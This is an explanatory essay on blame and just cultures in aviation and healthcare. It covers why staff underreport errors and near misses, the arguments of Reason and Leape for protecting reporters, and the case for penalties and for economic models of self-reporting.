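# Blame Cultures, Just Cultures and the Underreporting of Errors in Organizations

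## Errors, reports and the reasons to stay silent

Underreporting is the gap between the errors and other hazardous events that happen in an organization and those that its members report. It matters most in work such as flying, nursing and running a railway, where the person who makes a mistake may be the only one who knows of it, and where somebody else can make the same mistake with a worse result. An employer or regulator who learns of an error can punish the person who made it, promise not to, or follow some rule in between. Opponents of punishment argue that it teaches staff to keep quiet about errors, while supporters argue that it keeps staff careful.

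Discussions of this debate usually start with Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514. On December 1, 1974, the Boeing 727 was heading for Washington National Airport but diverted to nearby Dulles because of high crosswinds. It was still 44 miles out when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving it a minimum altitude. The captain took the minimum to be 1,800 feet, a figure on the approach chart that applied only closer to the airport. For the segment further out, the chart gave 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher number during the descent, discussed it with the crew and decided that it did not apply to them. The plane hit Mount Weather, in Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard.

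Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place, descending to 1,800 feet too soon. They missed the mountain, landed, and worked out afterwards what they had done. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), the crew told their company. The company looked into it, spoke to Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff at the Dulles tower, and tried the chart on several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. It concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, but it sent its own crews a notice warning them not to start down to the final altitude before checking the other minimums on the chart.

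NASA's *ASRS*, the US space agency's account of the aviation reporting system it runs, identifies the company as United Airlines and says the notice went only to United pilots because no channel existed for passing it to other airlines. Linda Connell, a retired director of that system, recalls in *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, that United had told the FAA about its crews' confusion and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". In both accounts, the notice did not go to TWA's pilots.

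Fear of punishment does not fully explain the flight 514 accident, because some people did report the danger. The United crew used a nine-month-old company program that let pilots leave out their names and promised them no punishment, but their warning went no further than the company. TWA itself and the US Air Force had also told the FAA that pilots could misread the words "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB blamed the agency for failing to act on a problem it had known about for years. At the public hearing, witnesses testified that people kept unsafe conditions from the FAA and the airlines because they were afraid of punishment. The witnesses asked for a system that gave immunity to anyone who reported, and NASA opened one in April 1976.

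### The terms

An *error* is an unintended departure from what a person meant to do or should have done. The glossary in the World Health Organization's guidance *Patient safety incident reporting and learning systems* (2020) counts both failing to carry out a plan as intended and applying a wrong plan as errors. Both occurred on Flight 514. The captain's plan to descend to 1,800 feet was wrong, and the first officer, who was flying, then let the plane sink below that altitude.

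A *violation* is a breach of a rule, whether deliberate or inadvertent. A pilot who knowingly flies below a published minimum to save time has committed a deliberate violation. Only an inadvertent violation is also an error, as when a pilot flies below the minimum after misreading a chart.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as United's approach in October 1974. Definitions vary, which makes figures harder to compare. The WHO glossary counts only incidents that never reached the patient, so it excludes a wrong pill swallowed without ill effect, though that is a near miss in the ordinary sense. A *self-report* comes from the person who made the error rather than from a colleague or an inspector.

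An organization has a *blame culture* when its usual response to an error is to find and punish the person nearest to it. The psychologist James Reason called the outlook behind this the person approach, which attributes errors to inattention, forgetfulness or carelessness and tries to remedy them by dealing with the individual. He contrasted it with a system approach, which starts from the conditions people work under and treats errors as consequences more than causes. *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* summarizes both approaches. It describes the person approach as still dominant in medicine, and says that blaming an individual is easier and more satisfying than blaming an institution. The Mount Weather crash offers some support for each approach. The FAA's later summary of the crash, *Boeing 727-231*, puts primary responsibility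 on the pilots for descending to an unsafe altitude. The investigators also named the crew's decision as the probable cause, but they traced that decision to the FAA's own unclear air traffic control procedures.

A *just culture* spares honest errors from punishment and keeps sanctions for reckless or deliberate acts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) gives the term a legal definition in aviation. Under that definition, front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence is not protected. The preamble adds that a just culture should not absolve people of their normal responsibilities. A just culture therefore still allows blame, and much depends on who decides which acts are protected.

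Confidentiality, anonymity and immunity get mixed up in this field, and the paper form that pilots send to NASA involves all three. The form has a strip for the pilot's name, address and telephone number. The report is *confidential* while NASA's analysts hold the strip, because they know who wrote it and can phone with questions, but do not pass the name on. It becomes *anonymous* once they post the strip back to the pilot, keep no record of it and remove identifying details from the text, because nobody, including NASA, can then tell who reported. The returned strip also serves as a receipt that can give the pilot *immunity*. If the FAA learns of the same event from its own sources and finds that the pilot broke a rule, the pilot can produce the strip, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension provided the breach was inadvertent and certain other conditions hold (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation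 Safety Reporting System*).

People who report errors can have one protection without another. A pilot whose report is anonymous from the start has no receipt, and so cannot easily claim a reward for sending it. A hospital can promise a nurse confidentiality and still discipline that nurse for what the report contains, if the manager who receives the report also decides on discipline.

### Why the number of reports misleads

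Most organizations can count reports and cannot count errors. The two are linked by a simple identity:

reports = events × reporting rate

Here the *reporting rate* is the share of reportable events that somebody reports. It is usually unknown, because nobody counts the events that go unreported.

Suppose a hospital's staff make 1,000 medication errors in a year and report one in ten, so the safety office receives 100 reports. The next year, better labels cut errors to 800, while a new head of nursing persuades staff that reporting is safe and worthwhile, and the office receives 300 reports. The hospital has become safer, but reports have tripled because the reporting rate rose from 10 percent to 37.5 percent. Someone who sees only the number of reports cannot distinguish this hospital from one where errors tripled and the reporting rate stayed the same.

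Conversely, a manager who frightens the staff could cut the hospital's reports from 300 to 100 while errors rose by a quarter, and then present the drop in reports to the board as progress.

Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. According to AOPA, NASA's system received 94,302 reports in 2017, or roughly 7,900 a month. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's newsletter *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That rise of more than a quarter could reflect more flying, more mistakes, more willingness to report, or new groups of reporters, such as drone operators, who got their own form in 2021. The totals alone don't show which. To separate the number of events from the reporting rate, someone has to count the events another way, for instance by observing a sample of the work or reviewing automatic recordings.

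The identity also assumes at most one report per event, but a pilot and a controller may both report the same close call, so NASA's analysts match such reports to each other. NASA also warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens, although people sometimes treat them as one. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, thought that its value lay in the stories people wrote, not in tallies of adverse events. A story can explain why a trained crew misread a chart. One report like United's would have been enough to warn TWA's pilots, whatever the reporting rate.

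### The reporter's choice

Whether a report gets written depends on what the person expects to follow. In its simplest form, a person reports when

penalty for reporting + effort − benefit < chance of being found out × penalty if found out

The left side is the net cost of speaking. The right side is the expected cost of silence.

Suppose a nurse has given a patient the wrong dose, without harm, and weighs the consequences of reporting it in days of lost pay. The nurse expects a 5-day penalty for reporting. The trouble of filling in the form is equivalent to losing half a day, and the satisfaction of helping to prevent a repeat is worth 1 day, so reporting means a net loss of 5 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 days. If the nurse says nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody finds out, and the penalty would then be 20 days. The average loss from silence is therefore only 2 days, so the nurse does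 not report the error.

The hospital can get the nurse to report in more than one way. If it cuts the penalty for reporters from 5 days to 1, the expected penalty for speaking up is half a day, and the nurse reports. If it leaves that penalty alone but audits its drug charts well enough to catch a quarter of errors, the expected penalty for silence is 5 days, and the nurse also reports. Raising the penalty for a concealed error to 50 days has the same effect. Protecting reporters and punishing concealment can therefore both encourage reporting, and economists have worked out how much smaller the penalty should be for people who report their own errors.

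When nobody else can discover an error, the chance of being found out is close to zero, and so is the right side of the inequality, however severe the penalty. Even full immunity may not be enough to get such an error reported. If the nurse faces no penalty but expects nobody to act on the form, reporting still takes half a day and brings no benefit. For these errors the benefit has to exceed the effort, so short forms and visible results matter as much as promises of immunity. According to the WHO guidance, staff will report if they are protected from blame and can see risks to patients falling.

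Research on health workers describes why they hesitate to report errors. *Assessment of nurse’s perceived just culture* cites fear of punishment or blame and doubt that reporting will improve anything. It links the fear to lawsuits, losing patients' trust, the reactions of patients and families, and losing a job. *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* adds damage to reputation. Employers control only some of these consequences, since a hospital that promises not to dismiss a nurse still cannot prevent a family from suing.

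The inequality does not describe how people think at the end of a night shift. Its terms depend on what the person believes, so a promise of immunity that staff do not trust does not lower the penalty term. The benefit term covers many motives, including conscience, professional duty and concern for the next patient, and these are not negligible. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of the reports to NASA's system do not involve a broken rule, so the people who sent them had no fine or suspension to avoid.

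### Three things that can be punished

"Punishing people who report" can mean several things, and arguments about blame often shift between them. It helps to distinguish punishment for the act of reporting, for the error that a report discloses, and for an error discovered by other means.

A nurse can be punished for *the act of reporting*, as when a manager gives worse shifts to someone who keeps sending in forms, or colleagues stop talking to them. This can happen even to a nurse who made no error and only reported a faulty pump.

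When a nurse is punished for *the error a report discloses*, the punishment is for the wrong dose, and the nurse's own report is the evidence. The manager may sincerely welcome reports and believe that the sanction concerns only the dose. But a nurse deciding whether to report has no reason to care whether the punishment is for the error or for reporting it, since either follows only if the nurse reports. Both penalties therefore belong on the left side of the inequality and discourage reporting.

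People have a reason to report their errors if they expect a heavier punishment when someone else discovers them. For example, a nurse who gave a wrong dose might report it because an auditor could find it in the drug chart. A hospital that forgave every error, however it came to light, would remove this reason to report along with the fear of punishment that keeps people silent.

Existing rules differ in which of these they cover. The European Union forbids employers, with some exceptions, to disadvantage staff in any way because of what they report, which protects both the act of reporting and the error disclosed. American aviation law bars the FAA from using a report to NASA in enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The pilot's returned strip also secures a waiver of the fine or suspension, even for errors the FAA detected itself, but only if the pilot reported within ten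 days.

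## The case for protecting people who report

The best-known arguments for protecting people who report errors come from James Reason and from doctors who wanted hospitals to copy aviation. Reason's chapter *Engineering a Safety Culture*, in his book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), explained how employers can persuade staff to report their own mistakes. In October 1997 Lucian Leape, a Harvard health policy professor who had practiced pediatric surgery for 25 years, put the case to Congress at a hearing on veterans' hospitals. The transcript is in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *VHA's Risk Management Policy and Performance* (1997). In March 2000 one issue of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, carried both Reason's *Human error* (2000) and *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, by Barach and Small, two Boston anesthetists who had studied reporting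 systems outside medicine.

Their shared argument has four premises:

1. Most errors are unintended, so the threat of punishment cannot deter them.
2. The person involved is often the only one who knows what happened.
3. Punishment gives that person a reason to keep quiet.
4. The conditions that produced the error stay in place and catch someone else.

If all four hold, an organization that punishes errors loses the information it needs to prevent them and gets very little in return.

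Leape told the committee that less than 1 percent of medical errors were due to real negligence. Reason cites higher figures for culpability. In aircraft maintenance, he reports, some 90 percent of quality lapses were judged blameless, and in his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the international aviation safety network GAIN, he says that aviation organizations judge around 10 percent of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. These figures are all judgments about blame, and Leape's was his own impression. They also don't show whether punishment could make people take more care. It might, for example, lead a nurse to read a label twice, even though nurses don't choose to misread labels. Reason, Carthey and de Leval argue, however, in *Diagnosing "vulnerable system syndrome"* (2001) that a moment's inattention is the least manageable part of the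 sequence that leads to an error, and that situations are far easier to change than people.

At the same hearing, Representative Joseph Kennedy raised a case that the first premise may not cover. A patient at a Boston veterans' hospital had died after receiving the wrong blood. The rules required staff to check the patient's wristband against the blood, but they had not. The hospital had reprimanded a doctor and two nurses. When its administrator cited Leape's argument for being less punitive, Kennedy answered that forgiving such failures for the sake of openness was "entering the realm of the bizarre". The premise applies only if the staff forgot the check rather than knowingly skipped it, and nobody at the hearing established which had happened.

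The second premise is strongest where work leaves few traces. Leape said he had never seen a medical record in which a doctor admitted a mistake. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a 2025 paper on hospital reporting, adds that witnesses may soon forget the details. Airliners leave far more evidence, and in the 1990s British Airways scanned the flight data recorder from every flight for unusual events. It still asked pilots to fill in a confidential questionnaire, because technical data did not explain why crews acted as they did. In an incident Reason invented to illustrate this, a crew starts its takeoff without setting the flaps. A recorder would show the flap setting, but only the crew could explain that the co-pilot felt overloaded and was unable to tell the captain.

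On the third premise, Leape wrote in his prepared statement that punishment "merely acts as an incentive to conceal". He added in person that "no one is going to report an error they can hide". He said that 2 to 3 percent of major errors reached hospitals' reporting systems, and blamed punishment for the low figure. But he also told the committee that hospital staff who filed reports usually heard nothing back, so fear was probably not the only cause.

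Leape's most striking evidence came from one nursing unit. After a training session on errors, its supervisor convinced her nurses that she would not punish them and wanted to know what was going wrong. They had been reporting about eight errors a month, and the next month they reported 160. Actual errors can hardly have risen 20-fold in a month, so the reporting rate must have risen steeply. However, Leape gave a figure for only one month after the change, and some of the 160 may have been old errors that the nurses had kept to themselves. The supervisor also showed interest in the errors as well as promising not to punish, so the increase can't be credited to the promise alone.

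Fear can also make the reports that people do send less useful. Reason quotes two specialists in aviation reporting, Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who warn that people will leave out their own part in an event if they do not trust the reporting system. A pilot might report that the plane descended too low without mentioning that the crew had been arguing. An organization could then receive many reports and still not learn why errors happen.

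### Active failures and latent conditions

The fourth premise rests on Reason's distinction between two kinds of cause. *Active failures* are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure. Their effects are usually immediate and short-lived. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have built into the system, often years earlier. Some, such as understaffing and fatigue, make errors more likely. Others, such as an alarm that goes off so often that nobody trusts it, weaken the defenses that should catch errors. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

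Reason, Carthey and de Leval combine a real death with an invented account of how a hospital handled it. A nurse was changing the syringe in a pump that fed morphine to a patient with stomach cancer. The hospital used two models of pump, one set in millimeters per hour and the other in millimeters per day. The nurse set an hourly pump as if it were a daily one, and the patient died of an overdose. If, for example, a day's morphine takes up 48 millimeters of the syringe, the correct setting is 48 on the daily pump and 2 on the hourly pump. A nurse who enters 48 on the hourly pump gives the patient a day's morphine in one hour.

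The wrong setting was the active failure. The latent conditions were the two incompatible scales and the understaffed shift. Two other nurses had recently made the same error, also on understaffed shifts. One noticed it immediately, and a ward sister caught the other's. The chief pharmacist and two senior doctors then asked for a single standard pump. Management refused because of the cost and sent senior nurses a memo about the difference between the models. After the death, the hospital suspended the nurse, gave a formal warning and provided retraining, but kept both pump models.

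The invented half of the story can illustrate the theory but isn't evidence for it. It also exposes a gap in the argument. Staff had reported both earlier errors and management knew about the danger, so more protection for reporters would not have saved this patient, though new pumps might have. The same authors mention better evidence for the fourth premise, a real series of 13 fatal accidents since 1975 in which staff injected medication into the fluid around the spinal cord. Different people made these errors, but the cases shared factors such as how drugs traveled from pharmacy to ward, how well junior doctors understood the risk, and how manufacturers designed and labeled the syringes.

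### The blame cycle

Managers who see only active failures can get caught in what Reason calls the *blame cycle*. It begins with the belief that people are free agents who can choose between safe and unsafe behavior. Errors then look at least partly deliberate, so managers respond with warnings, discipline or retraining. These responses don't address the latent conditions, and the errors continue. But the managers now believe they have dealt with the problem, so the next person to make the same error seems to be ignoring a clear warning. Managers see that person as more blameworthy and impose a heavier punishment, which is no more effective than the lighter one.

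In the morphine case, the nurse made the fatal error after management had circulated its memorandum. People who regard the memorandum as the remedy will think the nurse disregarded instructions, while those who regard the two pumps as the hazard will see the nurse as the third person caught by it.

Reason and his colleagues trace the habit of blaming to common biases. People attribute other people's mistakes to character and their own to circumstances. They tend to assume that bad things happen to bad people, and once they know how an event ended, they overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it. Blame is also convenient, because the last person to touch the equipment is easy to identify and an investigation that stops there does not reach the managers who chose the equipment. Reason adds that disciplining someone or writing another procedure relieves anxiety, because the organization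 can be seen to act.

The cycle continues only if errors stay visible, because managers can only punish the errors they find out about. If staff respond to punishment by hiding their errors, managers may conclude that the punishment worked. Reason, Carthey and de Leval describe institutions that feel safe because they have no reliable information about their dangers. Leape went furthest, telling Congress that punishment increases errors because it makes their underlying causes harder to find. He called punishment the "single greatest impediment to error prevention".

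### Why near misses matter

Organizations can learn the same lessons from near misses as from accidents, without waiting for somebody to get hurt, provided that both have the same causes. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending toward Nairobi misheard a clearance to 7,500 feet as 5,000 feet and set the autopilot to that altitude, which is about 300 feet below the level of the airfield. When the plane came out of the cloud, the crew saw the ground a little over 200 feet below, and the captain pulled up in time. If the cloud had been lower, investigators might have been studying the same mistake after a crash.

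Barach and Small reviewed 25 reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and interviewed people who ran them. They concluded that near misses occur 3 to 300 times as often as harmful events, which gives analysts far more cases to study. Near misses bring less legal risk, so people have fewer reasons to hide them. Analysts are also less prone to hindsight bias when they review them. Near misses also show how people recover from errors, as the captain did at Nairobi.

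Near misses depend on voluntary reporting even more than accidents do. A patient's death or an aircraft crash will usually lead to an inquiry whether or not anyone reports an error, but a wrong dose that does no harm may come to light only if the person who gave it reports it. Punishment therefore does the most damage to the reporting of near misses, which let organizations learn from errors without anyone being hurt.

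### The dispute over accident ratios

Safety managers often support the near-miss argument with a pyramid that dates from the 1930s. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. The belief that a number of smaller incidents precede every major one is now widespread in aviation and nuclear power, and *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work*, a study of harmless incidents in hospitals, traces it to Heinrich's theories. Many managers went further and assumed that reducing the small events at the base of the pyramid would proportionally reduce the disasters at the top.

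Heinrich's work is an odd source of support for opponents of blame, because he also pictured accidents as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly target the person, according to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. His ratio has also drawn much criticism. It can't be checked because the original records have not survived, and it combines events that may have little to do with each other. Injuries from tripping on the stairs of a chemical plant don't indicate whether a tank is about to burst, and studies of hazardous sites in Britain found no significant correlation between leaks and injuries that kept workers off the job. Reason and his colleagues agree, writing that the road to organizational catastrophe is "paved with falling or very low lost time injury rates".

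Two Swedish studies that Reason cites, mainly of accidents to individual workers, also count against a fixed ratio. In the first, a new incident reporting scheme led to more suggestions for improvement, but the accident rate did not drop significantly. In the second, workers also learned how to recognize and interpret critical incidents. The severity of injuries then fell by 56 percent, but accidents were as frequent as before. If serious accidents always made up the same share of the total, severity could not have fallen so far without a drop in the number of accidents.

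Defenders of near-miss reporting don't need a particular ratio of near misses to disasters. They need only show that some near misses have the same causes as disasters, and that analysts can tell which ones. United's early descent toward Dulles, for example, was a warning of the TWA crash. Barach and Small define a near miss as "indistinguishable" from a harmful event in everything except its outcome. That makes the claim of shared causes true by definition, but someone must still decide which reports meet the definition. This work can be expensive. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a textbook chapter, warns that many reports only remind operators of hazards they already understand and cannot easily avoid, and that spending the money directly on safety improvements might do more good.

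### What protection would involve, and how to test it

Reason draws five conditions for good reporting from the systems run by NASA and British Airways. People who report need as much protection from discipline as practical. The organization should keep their names confidential or remove them from the reports. The office that collects reports should be separate from anyone with the power to punish. Reporting should be easy, and people who report should get quick and useful feedback. The first three conditions are meant to build trust, and the other two encourage people to report.

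Reason would still punish sabotage, substance abuse and recklessness, and thinks staff themselves would find a blanket amnesty unfair. Leape wanted to keep watching for doctors whose work was dangerously poor, and to move the financial pressure from individuals to institutions. He proposed that hospitals pay for every injury that treatment caused, preventable or not, because a hospital, unlike a doctor acting alone, can redesign its systems.

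If the argument is right, reports should rise after an organization starts protecting people who report. The increase should be largest for errors that nobody else could have discovered, since fear keeps those hidden. If most of the additional reports are about events that supervisors already knew about, the increase is more likely due to a simpler form or a new instruction to file reports.

Reports should also fall if the organization withdraws the protection or breaks its promise. O'Leary and Chappell thought that disciplining even one person who reported could stop others from reporting, and Barach and Small say that reporting in aviation has dropped noticeably when trust has been damaged. Such a fall is stronger evidence that protection affects reporting than the initial rise is, because new reporting systems often come with publicity and training that could increase reports on their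 own.

Accidents should fall later, once people have read the reports and fixed the problems they describe. At British Airways, pilots' safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number the airline rated as high or severe risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. The timing fits the argument, although the airline did its own rating and other changes could have made its flights safer. If reports rose for years while an independent count of harm stayed level, Leape would be wrong that punishment is the greatest obstacle to preventing errors, though punishment could still make people hide their errors, as he claims.

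## The case for keeping punishment

People choose to skip checks, though supporters of punishment can agree with Reason and Leape that nobody chooses to misread a label. People who expect no consequences may also take less care in general. Immunity may let someone who breaks a rule on purpose escape the penalty by reporting it. As early as 1979, Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, attacked the immunity that came with reports to NASA. Injured patients and their families also want someone to answer for what happened, whether or not that prevents the next accident.

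### Settled rules that staff ignore

Wachter and Pronovost (2009) made the best-known argument for penalties in medicine. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, they urged hospitals to penalize clinicians who keep ignoring proven safety rules. Both doctors had helped to build the patient safety movement. Robert Wachter is at the University of California, San Francisco, and Peter Pronovost, then at Johns Hopkins, was known for introducing checklists that reduced infections.

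Their main example was hand washing. Infections that American patients pick up during treatment kill an estimated 100,000 people a year. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter wrote that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30 to 70 percent of the times they should. Hospitals had already put up posters and installed gel dispensers every few feet, so he no longer accepted that the system was mainly at fault. He complained that his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes, but that he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences.

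*Preventing Medical Errors* (Claims Journal, 2009) describes the penalties the two doctors proposed. Clinicians who persistently failed to wash their hands would be retrained and suspended without pay for a week. Surgeons who repeatedly skipped the "time out", a pause to double-check the plan before operating, would be suspended without pay for two weeks. Hospitals would first have to try warnings and counseling. *Personal accountability in healthcare* (Wachter, 2012) lists further conditions. Strong evidence must show that the rule prevents harm, and clinicians must know that they will answer for breaking it. The hospital must also have made the rule easy to follow and must check compliance fairly and openly.

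The last condition largely avoids the conflict with reporting. An observer can see whether a doctor uses the gel, so the hospital does not need doctors to report themselves and loses little information by punishing them. Observers might still hesitate to record a lapse that will cost a colleague a week's pay.

Wachter and Pronovost had better evidence that the existing approach had stalled than that penalties would work. Wachter wrote that neither had found a hospital that enforced meaningful penalties for habitual rule-breaking, so they had no results to show. A doctor who commented on Wachter's post described a hospital where the chief executive personally confronted staff who had not washed their hands, and where compliance rose from 7 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. The account is secondhand, and the staff may have responded more to being watched than to fear of punishment. Wachter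 also wrote that people "choose not to (or forget to)" wash their hands, and a hospital that counts lapses cannot easily tell which were deliberate.

Their argument was also political. They called "no blame" a tool for making care safer, not a moral principle. They warned that if doctors used it to excuse every lapse, legislators and regulators would conclude that the profession was protecting itself and would impose cruder penalties. Wachter later pointed to a double standard in American hospitals, some of which had disciplined nurses for reckless behavior while sparing doctors. Most American doctors were self-employed and could take their patients, and the revenue, to another hospital.

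### What organizations owe to injured people

A purely systemic explanation can leave people dissatisfied, as one of Wachter's cases shows. A 36-year-old man hit his head playing basketball and went to a small rural hospital with no brain scanner. The emergency doctor asked a neurologist at a larger hospital to accept him, but the neurologist refused, and refused again the next day as the patient got worse. Another doctor eventually accepted the transfer. When the patient deteriorated overnight, that doctor phoned the neurologist, who said he would see the patient in the morning, but the man died before then. The doctors had also missed a subtle abnormality on his scan. Wachter accepts that a better system might have helped, but regards the neurologist's refusal to come in as a personal failing.

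Patients' groups ask for a form of accountability that differs slightly from punishment. Action against Medical Accidents (AvMA), a British charity, supports around 3,000 people a year affected by lapses in care. Its chief executive, Whiteing (2026), writes in *Why independence matters, and why accountability still has a place* that when harmed people ask for accountability, they often want someone to acknowledge that something went wrong, explain why, and give them confidence that the organization will learn from it. He opposes a blame culture, but thinks silence and denial compound the original harm.

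AvMA's dispute with the British government in 2016 was more about confidentiality than immunity. The government wanted to create a "safe space" for healthcare investigations by prohibiting investigators from disclosing much of what staff told them. The charity's *Response to Department of Health Consultation* (2016) supported protecting staff from unfair employers and agreed that they should be able to report mistakes without punishment unless they had been grossly negligent or reckless. But AvMA objected to hiding evidence from the patient or family concerned. It argued that hospitals investigating themselves would have a conflict of interest in deciding what to reveal, and could not meet their legal duty of candour toward patients. It also argued that secrecy would make investigations less accurate, because families often notice inconsistencies in what staff say.

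Some bereaved relatives disagree. Scott Morrish, whose three-year-old son Sam died of sepsis, was told that Sam had been unlucky and that nothing could have saved him. Years later an ombudsman concluded that the death had been avoidable. Morrish blames the failed investigations on defensiveness and fear, and considers protected testimony essential to finding the truth. But he agreed with AvMA that hospitals should not be able to offer this protection, and he wanted it only for the independent national investigation body. According to AvMA's *Partial victory for openness as ‘safe space’ dropped for now*, the government dropped the plan for local investigations and kept it for the national body.

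A hospital could in principle give families much of what they ask for without disciplining anyone, by telling them everything and apologizing. Staff may still fear a lawsuit, but AvMA replies that staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) do not pay negligence claims personally, and that honesty tends to reduce lawsuits.

### A smaller penalty for people who report

The economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can get people to report their own offenses without giving up deterrence, at least under simple assumptions. They use the inequality from the first section but leave out the effort and benefit of reporting.

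Suppose a company could save money by illegally dumping waste. If it stays silent, inspectors have a chance *p* of catching it, and the fine is then *s*. The average cost of silence is *p* × *s*. The authority offers a different fine, *r*, to any company that reports itself. A company that has dumped waste will report if

r < p × s

Dumping therefore costs the company the smaller of *r* and *p* × *s*, and the company will dump only if that saves it more than this amount. If the authority sets *r* just below *p* × *s*, violators report, yet breaking the rule costs almost as much as before.

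With a 10 percent chance of detection and a fine of $100,000, silence costs $10,000 on average. The effect of the offer depends on the fine for companies that report:

| Fine for reporting | Do violators report? | Average cost of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | No | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | No | $10,000 |
| $9,900 | Yes | $9,900 |
| $0 | Yes | $0 |

A company that would save $8,000 by dumping obeys the law with or without the $9,900 offer. One that would save $15,000 dumps either way, but with the offer it reports the dumping. Only companies that would save between $9,900 and $10,000 start dumping because of the offer, and the authority can shrink that group by moving the reporting fine closer to $10,000. With full immunity, any company that could save money by dumping would dump and then report it.

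If 1,000 companies break the rule and there is no offer, inspectors catch about 100 and collect $10 million. With the offer, all 1,000 report and pay a total of $9.9 million. The authority collects nearly the same amount and learns of ten times as many violations. Kaplow and Shavell also pointed out that the authority saves the cost of detecting people who report, and that those people face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. The authority must still be able to catch companies that stay silent, because the reports depend on that threat.

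The discount for self-reporting has to be much larger than it first appears. The $9,900 fine is only slightly below the average cost of staying silent, but it is 90 percent below the fine for a company that inspectors catch. An employer that halves the penalty for staff who come forward may therefore receive no reports, even if it considers the discount generous.

### When the assumptions fail

Kaplow and Shavell modeled people who choose whether to do something harmful. Nurses choose how carefully to check a dose, though they don't choose to give a wrong one. Suppose that a second check lowers the chance of a wrong dose from 2 percent to 1 percent, and that a nurse who stays silent about an error has a 10 percent chance of losing 20 days' pay. Each unreported error then costs the nurse 2 days' pay on average, so the check saves an average of 0.02 days' pay, or nearly 10 minutes' pay in an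 eight-hour shift. If the hospital takes 1.9 days' pay from nurses who report, the check saves them about 9 minutes' pay. A nurse who would have spent five minutes on the check without this reporting policy will still do so under it.

A penalty cannot deter errors that no amount of care could have prevented, so the hospital loses nothing by waiving it in those cases. Nurses also cannot report errors that they never notice. The simple version of the model leaves out the hospital's main reason for wanting reports, which is to stop other nurses from making the same error. Including this benefit would favor a lower penalty for nurses who report their errors, or even a reward.

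The model also assumes that people know their chance of being caught. If half the nurses think it is 5 percent and half think it is 15 percent, the first group expects an average penalty of 1 day for staying silent and the second expects 3 days. With a 1.9-day penalty for reporting, only the second group reports. Cutting it to 0.9 days gets everyone to report, but the second group now expects less than a third of the penalty it did before for an error, and may take less care. The hospital can avoid some of this loss by doubling the penalty for concealment to 40 days. The two groups then expect average penalties of 2 and 6 days for staying silent, so a 1.9-day penalty is low enough for everyone to report.

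Attitudes to risk can make the problem easier or harder. A nurse who dreads a 20-day loss might accept a certain 2.5-day penalty to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing 20 days, so the hospital could set a higher penalty for reported errors and still receive the report. A nurse who would rather take a chance than accept a certain loss needs a larger reduction in the penalty for reporting.

Some penalties cannot be made small. If a hospital dismisses nurses who conceal errors and discovers 10 percent of concealed errors, a nurse is better off reporting only if the consequences are less than a tenth as bad as dismissal. The hospital could suspend nurses briefly for errors they report, but it cannot scale down a lawsuit or a nurse's shame, and these may already be worse than the risk of staying silent. It also cannot threaten those who conceal errors with anything much worse than dismissal. And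 employers sometimes have to remove people for safety's sake, so a surgeon whose report would reveal dangerous incompetence has good reason to stay silent, however much the hospital reduces the penalty for reported errors.

People consider more than the consequences for themselves when deciding whether to report an error. *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants did a production task where accidents could happen. Some had to report their accidents, while others could choose whether to. Dishonesty was common, but participants reported more accidents when reporting was compulsory, which Friesen and Gangadharan attribute to a dislike of lying. A duty to report may therefore help even when the chance of detection is low, because staying silent would feel like lying.

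### Cartels that confess

Governments have tried this approach on companies that secretly agree to fix prices. The US Department of Justice has had a leniency program since 1978, and in 1993 made it more attractive by allowing companies to qualify even after an investigation had begun. The first cartel member to confess and fully cooperate escapes government penalties, while the other members remain liable for theirs. Cartel members therefore cannot plan to break the law together and then all escape these penalties by reporting it.

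The rule also makes silence riskier. Suppose a company faces a fine of $100 million and investigators have a 10 percent chance of uncovering the cartel unaided. The expected fine for staying silent is then $10 million. If the company also thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a partner will confess first, its chance of being caught rises to 46 percent and the expected fine to $46 million. A nurse who makes an error while alone with a patient doesn't face this added risk, because there is no partner who might confess.

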